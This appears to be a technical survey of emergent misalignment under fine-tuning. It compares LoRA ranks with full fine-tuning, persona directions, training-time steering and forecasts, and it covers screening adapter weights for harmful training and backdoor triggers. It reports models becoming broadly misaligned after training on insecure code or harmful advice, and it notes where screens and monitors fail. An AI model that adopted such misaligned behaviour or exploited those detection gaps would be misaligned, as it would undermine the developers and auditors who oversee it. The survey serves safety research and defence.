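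The result comes almost entirely from one model. A single-seed comparison on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct was consistent with it, with 16 misaligned answers out of 400 after LoRA and 1 out of 160 after full fine-tuning. On Gemma-2-27B, which is from a different family, insecure code produced only borderline misalignment (1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control), so that model was poorly suited to testing whether full fine-tuning would reduce the effect.

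### Openly harmful data

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning cut misalignment about tenfold for insecure code but made little difference for bad medical advice. Insecure code is covert data, since nothing in its text signals harm, whereas bad medical advice is overt data because its harmful recommendations are in plain language. On Qwen2.5-32B, bad medical advice led to 25.1% misaligned answers with LoRA and 22.1% with full fine-tuning, while good medical advice led to at most 1%. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice had a similar effect on the 7B model, at about 24%.

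The explicit harmfulness of a dataset does not predict how far the misaligned behaviour spreads. Drake and Eberstadt had samples from four datasets rated for explicit harm and compared the ratings with how misaligned the models were after full fine-tuning.

| Training data | Explicit harm, rated 0–100 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48 | 21.7% |
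| Risky financial advice | 53 | 13.9% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66 | 6.4% |

One proposed explanation is that broad misalignment depends on how close the trained task is to general misbehaviour. A model that learns to give harmful medical advice may become broadly misaligned just by fitting the examples, however much capacity it has. Insecure code is further from general misbehaviour, so a model can learn it separately if the training method allows. This explanation correctly predicted that LoRA training on harmful medical advice would cause broad misalignment, but it remains tentative because a direct measure of distance barely separated code from medicine.

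In two studies that included overt data, raising the rank increased misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice and sycophantic answers. The average misalignment rate was 7% at r = 4, 23% at r = 16 and 29% at r = 128, with one seed per combination. In separate runs with three seeds, full fine-tuning on misinformation and risky financial advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 37%. On the misinformation data, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 12% to 18% with LoRA at r = 16 and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning.

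These adapters covered only the query and value matrices and were trained on 1,000 examples per dataset, so those with r = 4 may have learned too little to show much misalignment. If so, the increase with rank would resemble the result for Qwen2.5-32B at the lowest learning rate. The averages also combine covert and overt data, so we can't tell whether rank affected the two differently.

Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B to give racist answers about photographs of faces. They then asked it about unrelated images and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average score rose from 39.1 at r = 8 to 70.7 at r = 128, then levelled off, reaching 71.4 at r = 256. These averages use only the worst of three answers to each question, so they are not comparable with the percentages above.

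The choice of test affected the result as much as the rank did. On questions without images, the score at r = 8 was 1.2, about what an unharmed model would get. A developer who tested that adapter only on text would have concluded that the low rank had prevented the problem.

Stopping early is also less effective when the data is openly harmful. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated their experiment with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. Misalignment appeared at about 39% progress, compared with 93% for code, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task performance without it.

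### How small an adapter can be enough

In June 2025, researchers reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct by training an adapter on just one of its 64 layers. They tried four layers, each at ranks 4 and 32. The effect was strong with the adapter on layer 21 or 41, moderate on layer 31 and almost absent on layer 51.

A one-layer adapter with r = 32 has half as many parameters as an adapter with r = 1 that covers the same matrices in all 64 layers. Broad misalignment therefore needs very little capacity. Within a single layer, r = 32 generally had a stronger effect than r = 4, as expected if the smallest adapters struggle to learn at all. These comparisons are approximate because the experimenters judged the strength of the effect from plots of alignment and coherence scores and by reading answers, and all the adapters made the model less coherent.

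According to Domingues and colleagues, even a single rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment. The scaling factor α complicates comparisons with larger adapters. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in one setup with a single rank-one adapter at α = 256, and in another with rank-32 adapters throughout the model at α = 64. The standard multiplier, α/r, is 256 in the first setup and 2 in the second. A low-rank adapter can thus have a large multiplier, so a developer who lowers r should check what happens to α/r.

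Placement may also explain why some adapters barely change a model's behaviour. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, the average rate of misaligned behaviour in Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%, although the adapters had trained normally. This model has ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the adapters did not modify the corresponding parts of the other 48.

### Comparisons to run before trusting a rank

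A developer who wants to choose r partly for safety should train at least one low-rank and one high-rank adapter, each at several learning rates, and compare them at similar held-out performance on the task. Comparing them after the same number of steps could make an adapter look safer only because it has learned less. Saving checkpoints makes the comparison easier and shows whether misalignment appears only late in training.

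Each setting needs several seeds. Eight hundred answers are enough to distinguish rates of 1% and 3% in two particular models, but the rate ranged from 0.1% to 5.5% across the five runs at r = 32, so a single run per rank can easily put the ranks in the wrong order. With only 10 answers to each of the eight standard questions, sampling error alone would hide a difference of two percentage points.

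Every run should have a matched control. The misalignment rate should be reported both for all answers and for coherent prose. The tests should include the kinds of input the finished model will receive, including images if it accepts them. They should also cover more behaviours than the eight questions do, since those questions missed the discrimination that Domingues and colleagues found after training on insecure code.

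If a developer knows that the dataset contains insecure code, changing the prompts may help more than changing the rank. Drake and Eberstadt added text to the training prompts that presented the code as a legitimate security exercise. At r = 32, misalignment fell from about 5% to zero in 800 answers for each of three seeds. The model also learned less of the insecure coding, which fell from about 27% to 10% of its code. The developer should still test the model with prompts that resemble the added text, because Dubiński and colleagues found that similar wording could bring out misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on data framed as educational.

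Neither a low rank nor full fine-tuning reliably prevents broad misalignment. A low rank reduced misalignment in the 7–9B models, but on Qwen2.5-32B, rank 1 produced the most misalignment of any rank in the sweep. With full fine-tuning, insecure code caused almost no misalignment in that model, but bad medical advice made about a fifth of its answers misaligned. A developer who has not inspected the data cannot know which of these cases applies.

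## Separating the effect of rank from size, direction and data

Drake and Eberstadt found that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code made it broadly misaligned under LoRA but hardly at all under full fine-tuning. Rank could explain this difference, but the two methods also change the weights by different amounts and in different directions, and the effect depends on the data as well. A forecaster needs to know which of these factors matters, because each requires a different measurement.

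### Shrinking the update

Perhaps full fine-tuning keeps insecure coding narrow because it is free to change the weights a great deal. If so, forcing it to make a smaller update should produce more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ₀ is the list of original weights and θ the current one. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

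| Penalty λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure coding | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Misalignment stayed near zero at every setting, while the insecure coding disappeared. But the misalignment rate rose from one answer in 800 to nine in 800, a difference that chance alone would produce about 1% of the time. The most likely reason is that the unpenalized model answered mostly in code, which left little prose that could count as misaligned.

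Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the structure of the update matters and its size does not, but their penalty experiment supports only a weaker claim. At the two largest penalties the model no longer wrote insecure code, so it had no trained behaviour left to spread. Their full fine-tuning run at a learning rate of 0.000003 is better evidence. It should also have produced a smaller update, yet the model fitted the data as well as it did with LoRA and still gave few misaligned answers. The penalty experiment used one seed and only insecure code, so it can't show whether a smaller update would limit the spread of bad medical advice.

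The activation measurements are another reason to doubt that size is the explanation. On a fixed set of answers, full fine-tuning moved the model's activations about 1.75 times as far as the r = 1 adapter did, but that adapter had the highest misalignment rate in the rank sweep.

### Truncating the update

To test rank after training, Drake and Eberstadt kept only the R strongest singular directions of each update. In the model fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, misalignment rose steadily as they restored more directions, and it approached the full update's rate of about 22% by R = 256. The model trained on good medical advice stayed near zero at all four values of R they tried. They take this as evidence that many directions contribute to the broad misalignment.

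However, truncation reduces an update's size as well as its rank. If the 64 strongest directions hold 40% of an update's energy, keeping only those directions reduces its norm to √0.4, or 63%, of the original. The gradual recovery could come from either change. Rescaling each truncated update to its original norm, as Cai and colleagues did with reinforcement-learning updates, would separate the effect of rank from that of size.

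This effect also doesn't require a high-rank update. Training the same model on the same medical data using LoRA with r = 32 made it about as misaligned as full fine-tuning did. The number of directions in the full fine-tuning update therefore reflects how that method produced the behaviour, not how many directions the behaviour requires.

The same test was inconclusive for insecure code. Truncated updates from insecure-code training gave at most 1.5% misaligned answers, and truncated updates from the secure-code control gave up to 1.25%. Drake and Eberstadt therefore examined the model's activations instead. They subtracted the average activation over aligned answers from the average over misaligned ones, and they call the difference a persona direction. An update that makes the model behave like a generally bad character should move its activations along this direction.

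For the insecure-code update from full fine-tuning, the cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction was about −0.12 with one singular direction retained, −0.08 with 32 and −0.08 with all of them. For the LoRA update at r = 32, it was +0.14. If full fine-tuning had first learned a general bad character and then masked it with many weaker changes, removing the weaker directions should have exposed a positive cosine at some rank, but none appeared.

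The negative sign matters less than the difference between the methods. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the measurement on answers that the instruct model had given to other questions before fine-tuning. There, LoRA on insecure code also gave slightly negative cosines, from −0.03 at r = 1 to −0.08 at r = 64, compared with −0.21 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved the instruct model against the persona direction, by nearly as much as insecure code did (−0.065 and −0.073 on average), so this movement is not a response to harmful data.

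### How much of the update lies on the persona direction

A forecaster with access only to the weights would want to find the persona direction in the update itself. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. In Qwen2.5-32B the list has 5,120 entries. For any matrix that writes to it, the share of the update's energy along a direction p of length one is

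‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

In the toy update with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), if p is the second output coordinate, its share is (16 + 25)/50 = 82%. A random direction in two dimensions would receive 50% on average, so p receives 1.64 times the chance share. In 5,120 dimensions, the chance share is 1/5,120, or about 0.02%.

Drake and Eberstadt calculated this ratio for five late layers, pooling four seeds.

| Method and starting model | Insecure code | Secure code |
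|---|---|---|
| LoRA, base | 3.15 | 1.37 |
| LoRA, instruct | 3.68 | 1.71 |
| Full fine-tuning, base | 1.32 | 1.28 |
| Full fine-tuning, instruct | 1.43 | 1.45 |

Only LoRA on insecure code stands out, at about 3.7 times chance for the instruct model, compared with 1.4 for full fine-tuning. Even so, a ratio of 3.68 means that only 3.68/5,120, or about 0.07%, of the update's energy lies along p. If one of the adapter's 32 directions lay exactly along p and all were equally strong, the share would be 3.1%, or 160 times chance. Inspecting the strongest singular directions would therefore be very unlikely to reveal p.

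The finding also depends on how one obtains the direction. Drake and Eberstadt derived theirs from the answers of LoRA models trained on insecure code, the same kind of model that then scored highest. They built a second direction without harmful training, by instructing the original instruct model to be evil or ethical and taking the difference between the average activations. They predicted that LoRA's insecure-code update would favour this direction too, but it didn't. Every combination of method and data scored between 1.04 and 1.49.

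This failure is harder to dismiss because the second direction can cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to the activations of the untouched instruct model, 11.5% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none of 800 when they added the original direction at the same strength. So the direction with the greater effect on this model's behaviour left no clear trace in the weights, and it is also the one a developer could compute before seeing a misaligned model.

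### Steering during training

Interventions can test whether a direction matters without relying on its share of the update. When Drake and Eberstadt deleted the medical model's own persona direction from its activations, misaligned answers fell from about 21% to 10%, while deleting a random direction left the rate near 22%. The persona direction therefore accounts for part of the misaligned behaviour in the finished model.

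They also steered models during full fine-tuning by adding or subtracting a persona direction at every training step, then switched the steering off before testing. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Model, data and steering | No steering | Persona direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, bad medical advice, steered away | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| 32B, bad medical advice, steered away | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |
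| 32B, insecure code, steered toward | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.58% |

Steering away from the persona direction during training made the models more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt propose that training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the medical data requires an activation of 5 along the direction, and the steering subtracts 4. Training then has to produce an activation of 9, all of which remains when the steering stops.

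The insecure-code result is weak evidence about whether an update that moves the model along the direction would make it misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt take it as evidence that pushing a model along the direction is not enough to install broad misalignment, but compensation would also lead us to expect no increase in misalignment. If the steering supplies the activation during training, the weights need not learn to produce it, and it vanishes when the steering stops. Drake and Eberstadt cite earlier work that used this kind of steering to prevent a model from acquiring a trait.

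Deleting the direction's component throughout training avoids the problem of a fixed offset. With LoRA on insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers from about 5% to 1% on average over three seeds, while deleting a random direction left them at about 5%. In the one seed with a reported comparison, 8.0% of the model's code was insecure, compared with 10.4% when the random direction was deleted. So for this dataset at least, one direction accounts for much of the spread of misalignment but rather little of the trained tendency to write insecure code.

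### Changing activations and changing gradients

Nadaf ran a more drastic version of this experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then applied the same operation to the weights. Nadaf derived the persona subspace from the model before any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and once after one describing a careful writer. Since only the description differed, any difference in the answer's activations came from it. The main directions of these differences, at most four in each of three layers, formed the subspace.

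Nadaf then trained LoRA adapters on risky financial advice and removed the subspace from the activations at every step. In separate runs, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removed the same subspace from their gradients, so that no update could point along it. The last column shows how often the models still gave the bad financial advice they had learned.

| Intervention during training | Broad misalignment | Trained behaviour |
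|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed from activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| Output matrices only, gradients unchanged | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradients removed | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| Output matrices only, persona part of gradients alone kept | 11.5% | 50.7% |

Removing the subspace from the activations completely prevented broad misalignment, but it also eliminated the trained behaviour. These results are not independent, because Nadaf measured both with the same alignment score, and any intervention that makes all answers more aligned will reduce both. It remains unclear whether the removal affected something specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to take on a bad character.

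Other evidence ties the subspace to misalignment. When Nadaf added its leading direction to the activations of the untouched model, the misalignment rate rose with the size of the added vector and reached 45.4% with 98% of the answers still coherent. A random vector of equal size did not have this effect. Removing the subspace from a model after harmful training eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so the subspace matters more while the behaviour is forming than afterwards.

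Removing the same subspace from the gradients had no effect. The activation and gradient runs trained different sets of matrices, so each needs comparing with its own control, but the contrast is clear either way. Removing the subspace from the gradients may fail because training can still change the persona activations indirectly. Suppose an early layer can write along a direction q, and a later, unchanged layer converts each unit along q into half a unit along the persona direction p. An update that adds 2 units along q then raises the activation along p by 1, although the update itself has no component along p.

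The amount an update writes along p does not determine how far the finished model's activations move along p, because the other layers also contribute. This is a serious problem for predictors that look for a known direction in the weights. Nadaf found the same problem in finished models, where the persona part of the updates made up only 0.3% of the total change, no more than a random part of equal size would, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. Measuring the movement along p requires running the model on some text and comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning.

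### Do misaligned models change the same part of the weights?

A predictor might work better if it used directions from the updates of known misaligned models. Nadaf cites a 2025 finding by Arturi and colleagues that different narrow tasks update overlapping low-rank subspaces of the weights. If harmful tasks share such a subspace and harmless ones don't, a new update's overlap with that subspace could serve as a warning of misalignment.

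The comparison with harmless training is essential because Altaf found that updates trained on different kinds of harmless text also overlap more than random subspaces do.

Nadaf built an eight-dimensional shared weight subspace from three models, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice, and then prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights within it. This reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers more than blocking a random subspace did, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also lost much of its ability to portray a bad character on request, which blocking the random subspace did not affect. Nadaf did not build a comparable subspace from harmless fine-tuning runs, so it is unknown how much of the shared subspace is specific to harmful training.

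The three models' activations also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. But all three models were trained on questions and advice, so the similarity might reflect the format of the data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions from more varied data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04.

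They also tested the two directions by removing each from the medical model. Removing the model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction learned from insecure code raised it to 15.28%. Removing a direction learned from one kind of harmful data can therefore increase misalignment in a model trained on another kind.

The format of the training data also affected the misalignment rate. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as requests for advice, while keeping the content. They found that advice was more effective than code at inducing misalignment, and that the less effective format lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average across their datasets and models. Any comparison between "medical" and "code" adapters therefore mixes the effects of the data's subject and its format.

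Variety of subject alone is less likely to be the cause. Nadaf trained one model on harmful data from four domains and another on a harmless mixture of equal size and variety. The misalignment rate was 26.9% for the first model and 1.0% for the second.

### Forecasting from the first training step

Nadaf also tried to forecast misalignment from the direction of the first update, before the optimizer takes a second step. The forecast uses a margin for each test question, which is the log-probability the model assigns to a misaligned answer minus the log-probability it assigns to an aligned one. Training has moved the model towards misalignment if the margin rises. For test question i and dataset D, the forecast is

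Rᵢ = ⟨∇Mᵢ, u⟩, with u = −sign(∇L)

Here ∇Mᵢ is the gradient of the margin and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss on D, both at the original weights. The vector u contains only signs because Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount. If the margin's gradient is (2, −1) and the first step is (1, 1), the forecast is 2 − 1 = 1, so the margin should rise.

Nadaf fine-tuned on the insecure and educational versions of the code data with three seeds each and measured the margins at six points, from step 20 to step 375. Across 75 groups of questions, the correlation between the forecast and the actual change was 0.77 to 0.80. The correlation was as strong at step 20 as at the end, so whatever makes some questions more susceptible than others is present almost from the start.

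The forecast is much worse at comparing datasets. The forecast from one version of the code predicted the changes after training on the other version nearly as well. The insecure code scored higher than the educational code in 69% of the question groups, but the average difference was only about 7% of the level the two had in common. Ordinary harmless chat and a control that paired the insecure-code prompts with the wrong answers both scored higher than the insecure code, so a developer who screened datasets by this score would reject the harmless chat before the insecure code.

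Measured the same way, the finished updates of the three misaligned advice models pointed towards higher margins a fifth to a seventh as strongly as the first step on insecure code did. Later training evidently moves the weights in a direction the first step doesn't indicate. The small advantage of insecure code in the forecast also didn't carry over to judged answers, where the educational models were, if anything, more misaligned.

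### Predictions from activations and training loss

The model's activations before fine-tuning can also help predict which prompts will draw harmful answers afterward. Li and colleagues averaged these activations over the training prompts and measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from that average to each of 822 real user prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

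That figure is probably optimistic. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, and it comes from the layer that worked best for each combination. Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the advice datasets, and they leave more room for a harmful reply. This may explain part of the result for those datasets, but not for insecure code, which showed no such tendency. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answers were, and distance predicted almost none of that variation.

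Li and colleagues also instructed models to be evil without fine-tuning them, and found no consistent relation between distance and harm. They argue that fine-tuning therefore does not simply switch on a general evil persona, since that should affect near and distant prompts alike. The result limits how much the persona direction can explain, but it is compatible with a persona that some prompts elicit more readily than others.

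In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) projected each test prompt's activations from before fine-tuning onto 150 random directions, then fitted a model to predict from these projections how harmless the model's answers would be after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variation in scores. In Zhang and colleagues' slides, the typical error is 3 to 7.5 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than when always predicting the average score. These tests covered Qwen models trained with LoRA, one layer at a time.

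Like the first-step forecast, both methods rank questions for a given training run, so they could help a developer decide where to test a fine-tuned model. To decide whether to train on a dataset at all, a developer needs a forecast of its overall effect, and the training loss is the obvious starting point for that.

In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under many learning schedules, looking for runs that fitted the data equally well but were less misaligned. On the 24 original questions, the run with the lower loss in some pairs scored up to 17 points better on harmlessness. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such gap was about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Over 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between training loss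 and alignment score was 0.84.

For that model and dataset, once the loss is known, only a few points of variation remain for a spectral predictor to explain. But the experiment varied the learning schedule and not the adapter rank, and the relation differs for other data. On insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt's adapters with the lowest losses were generally the least misaligned. Predicting breadth from loss therefore requires knowing what kind of data the model was trained on.

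### Capacity and distance from a broad solution

Drake and Eberstadt offer a possible explanation for why lower loss has opposite effects. It combines the capacity hypothesis with how far each dataset is from a broad solution, which is a change that makes the model behave badly in general.

Data far from a broad solution, as insecure code supposedly is for Qwen2.5-32B, should cause broad misalignment only if the fine-tuning method has too little capacity to learn the skill separately. When the data is close to a broad solution, as bad medical advice supposedly is, the model takes what Drake and Eberstadt call the direct route, regardless of capacity. Lower loss therefore means more misalignment for nearby data, but may mean less for distant data once the model has learned enough to separate the skill.

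Drake and Eberstadt's direct measure of distance barely separates medical advice from insecure code, so they rely on how the training loss changes when they push activations along the persona direction. If the loss falls, the general bad character helps the model fit the data. At the start of training, the slope for insecure code was −0.52 along the persona direction and close to zero along a random direction. But the slope along the persona direction was −0.37 for secure code, so most of the benefit does not come from the security holes.

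After full fine-tuning, the size of the slope was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme-sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The misalignment rates follow the same order, an order that ratings of how openly harmful each dataset is had not predicted. With four datasets, a random ordering would match one time in 24. The slopes come from finished models, which a developer could test for misalignment directly. The measure also fails on Qwen2.5-7B, where the slope for medical advice was only 0.013 although about 24% of the answers were misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this smaller model became misaligned by the direct route, without needing the persona direction to lower its loss.

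### What the account predicted and what could refute it

The account's one successful advance prediction was that LoRA on bad medical advice would produce broad misalignment. This was a safe prediction because other researchers had already released misaligned LoRA models trained on the same medical data. Almost any theory in which harmful advice spreads under full fine-tuning would also predict that it spreads under LoRA.

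The riskier predictions were less successful. The expected ordering of r = 1 above r = 64 did not hold at the lowest learning rate, so one can predict from capacity only if one also knows how far training has progressed. Drake and Eberstadt also expected directions built from the harmful training texts to induce misalignment in the unmodified base model, but none of the three did so reliably better than a random direction.

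Other results fit the account only in hindsight. Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o, and Drake and Eberstadt suggest that this dataset may lie closer to a broad solution in GPT-4o than in Qwen2.5-32B. Nobody outside OpenAI can test this for now, because it requires measuring the distance in GPT-4o. Without such measurements, almost any new result could be made to fit the account by inferring a dataset's distance from whether its effects spread.

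A proper test would fix the measure of distance before training, using, for example, the prompt distance of Li and colleagues or the slope of the loss at the original weights. The experimenter would then use adapters of several ranks and full fine-tuning to train models on datasets at different distances, and compare models matched on held-out loss and update norm. If the effects of training on a distant dataset spread just as far at every rank and under full fine-tuning, capacity would not be the explanation. If full fine-tuning learned a nearby dataset well without causing broad misalignment, that would count against the other half of the account.

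The format experiment suggests a less demanding version. Rewriting insecure code as advice should bring it closer to the test questions without changing its content. If the account is right that distance matters, Qwen2.5-32B should become more misaligned on the rewritten data, even under full fine-tuning. The comparison should also include another model family in which LoRA clearly produces broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt would try Llama-3 first.

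## Screening finished adapters by their spectra

Someone who downloads an adapter may want to know, before running it, whether its maker trained it to do something harmful. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. For image adapters suspected of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), generating a test image may itself be illegal. An adapter's description is often little help. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 public adapters for image generators and found detailed training records for only 21%. The weights are always available, so several groups have tried to screen adapters by weights alone.

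### From an adapter file to a score

The file contains the two factors, B and A, for each adapted matrix, but a screen should compare their products. Doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged, as does replacing them with BG and G⁻¹A for any invertible r by r matrix G. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, warn that a classifier trained on the raw factors may learn these arbitrary differences. They avoid the problem with a standard shortcut that finds the singular values of BA without computing the full product. It writes B as Q_B R_B, where Q_B has perpendicular columns of length one and R_B is only r by r, and does the same for Aᵀ. Then

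BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The small matrix in brackets has the same nonzero singular values as the whole update. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with r = 16, finding them this way takes on the order of 2 million operations, compared with 268 million for the direct route.

The screener then computes three kinds of features for each matrix. Size features include the update's norm and its largest singular value. Shape features, such as stable rank and effective rank, describe how evenly the singular values are spread. Doubling α doubles the size features but leaves these shape features unchanged. Direction features compare the update's singular vectors with a reference, usually the average of some adapters known to be harmless. The adapter rank r is a poor feature by itself. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) audited 26 public adapters in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* and found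 that the number of directions distinguishable from noise was typically much smaller than r.

The last step is to fit a classifier to adapters whose training is known. Most of these studies use logistic regression, which computes

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

where x is the list of features and the fitted numbers w and b determine how each feature affects the score p. The screen flags an adapter if p exceeds a threshold. A common measure of its quality is the AUC, here the chance that a random harmful adapter scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

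The reference adapters must come from the same base model as the adapter being screened. Two models with the same architecture can store equivalent features in different coordinates, so their updates for the same task may not point in the same direction. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) calculate that, if the coordinates are independent and the energy is evenly spread, the cosine between two such updates should typically be below about 0.007 for a 12-layer model. Their experiments, on image models, support calibrating direction features separately for each base model.

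### Thirty-eight adapters for one model

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether such features reveal what an adapter was trained to do. Paul fixed the hypotheses in advance and made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with r = 8 on the query and value matrices. Most of the adapters were trained on Anthropic's collection of answer pairs, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer. The last column shows how often the models complied with 330 harmful requests.

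| Group | How Paul made them | Adapters | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Supervised training on the preferred answers | 10 | 11.2% |
| Inverted harmlessness | DPO favouring the more harmful answer | 8 | 26.6% |
| Inverted helpfulness | DPO favouring the less helpful answer | 6 | 15.3% |
| Steering | A direction from the activations written into the weights, without training | 10 | Incoherent output |
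| Earlier pilot | DPO | 4 | – |

The classifier, trained on 23 adapters and tested on 11, separated harmless adapters from all the others with an AUC of 1.00. It also had an AUC of 1.00 on each of the six pairings of the harmless, inverted-harmlessness, inverted-helpfulness and refusal-steering groups.

Size features could not identify the objective. In a preliminary test on six preference-trained adapters, they had an AUC of 0.275 for distinguishing inverted harmlessness from inverted helpfulness, while shape features had an AUC of 1.00. In the main experiment, the classifier relied mostly on direction features, giving them on average ten times the weight of shape features and thirty times the weight of size features.

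Paul then compared the classifier's scores with harmful compliance in the 24 adapters from the first three groups. The rank correlation was 0.72, above the preset success threshold of 0.60.

### What the perfect scores may have measured

The harmless adapters all came from supervised training, and the trained harmful ones all came from DPO, so a classifier could separate them by recognizing DPO. The experiment had no harmless adapters trained by DPO on correctly labelled preferences, which are needed to rule this out. Altaf's swapped-preference control left the spectral shape almost unchanged, which suggests that shape features might be poor at distinguishing such adapters from the harmful ones.

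This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between inverted harmlessness and inverted helpfulness, because both groups used DPO with the same settings and differed only in their data. However, every adapter in these two groups used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and within a group the main difference was the number of training steps, from 50 to 2,000. The adapters in a group may therefore be little more than snapshots of one run. A random split puts adapters very similar to the test adapters in the classifier's training set, so the classifier may identify a particular run without being able to detect harmful training on new examples.

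This comparison also had only five test adapters. If three belonged to one group and two to the other, random scores would separate them perfectly one time in ten. Using the value matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.83, with an uncertainty range from 0.25 to 1.00.

The correlation of 0.72 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier could reach it without measuring how harmful each adapter is. Harmless adapters scored near 0.001 and preference-trained ones near 0.999, so the score mostly shows which side of the boundary an adapter is on, as Paul acknowledges. A label giving only the training method could reach a rank correlation of 0.85 on these 24 adapters if every preference-trained adapter complied more often than every harmless one.

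Within the inverted-harmlessness group, compliance rose with the update's norm (rank correlation of about 0.99). But it rose almost as consistently with the number of training steps (0.986), and longer training enlarges the update. If a screener already knows what kind of harm the adapters were trained for, the norm may help to rank them by severity, but a harmless adapter trained for 2,000 steps may also have a large norm.

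The classifier failed completely on adapters made by another method. After training on harmless and DPO adapters, it gave every steering adapter a lower harm score than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a screen needs separate calibration for each training method. However, the steering adapters were broken and produced incoherent text. A small safety classifier rated 99.4% of their output unsafe, but GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 answers because of the incoherence. The result shows that the screen can confidently misjudge an unfamiliar kind of update, but not how well it would work on functioning adapters made by other methods.

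### What the strongest directions reveal

If the direction of an update matters more than its size, it would help an auditor to know what each direction does. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the 20 strongest output directions of the update to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. They record the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and the model's activations while it processes ordinary conversations. They then flag any prompt whose activations have a cosine outside this range for at least one direction.

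False alarms become rarer as more ordinary samples widen the observed range. After n − 1 ordinary samples, the chance that the next one sets a new minimum or maximum in a given direction is 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and two such matrices per layer has 1,280 directions, so its false-alarm rate after a million samples is at most about 0.26%.

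| Fine-tuned models | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, LoRA (five triggers) | 66.7–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoors, full fine-tuning (three triggers) | 93.3–100% | about 0.6% |
| Backdoors, reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Trained to suppress harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

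The lowest detection figure for backdoors comes from a model whose trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with different trigger words.

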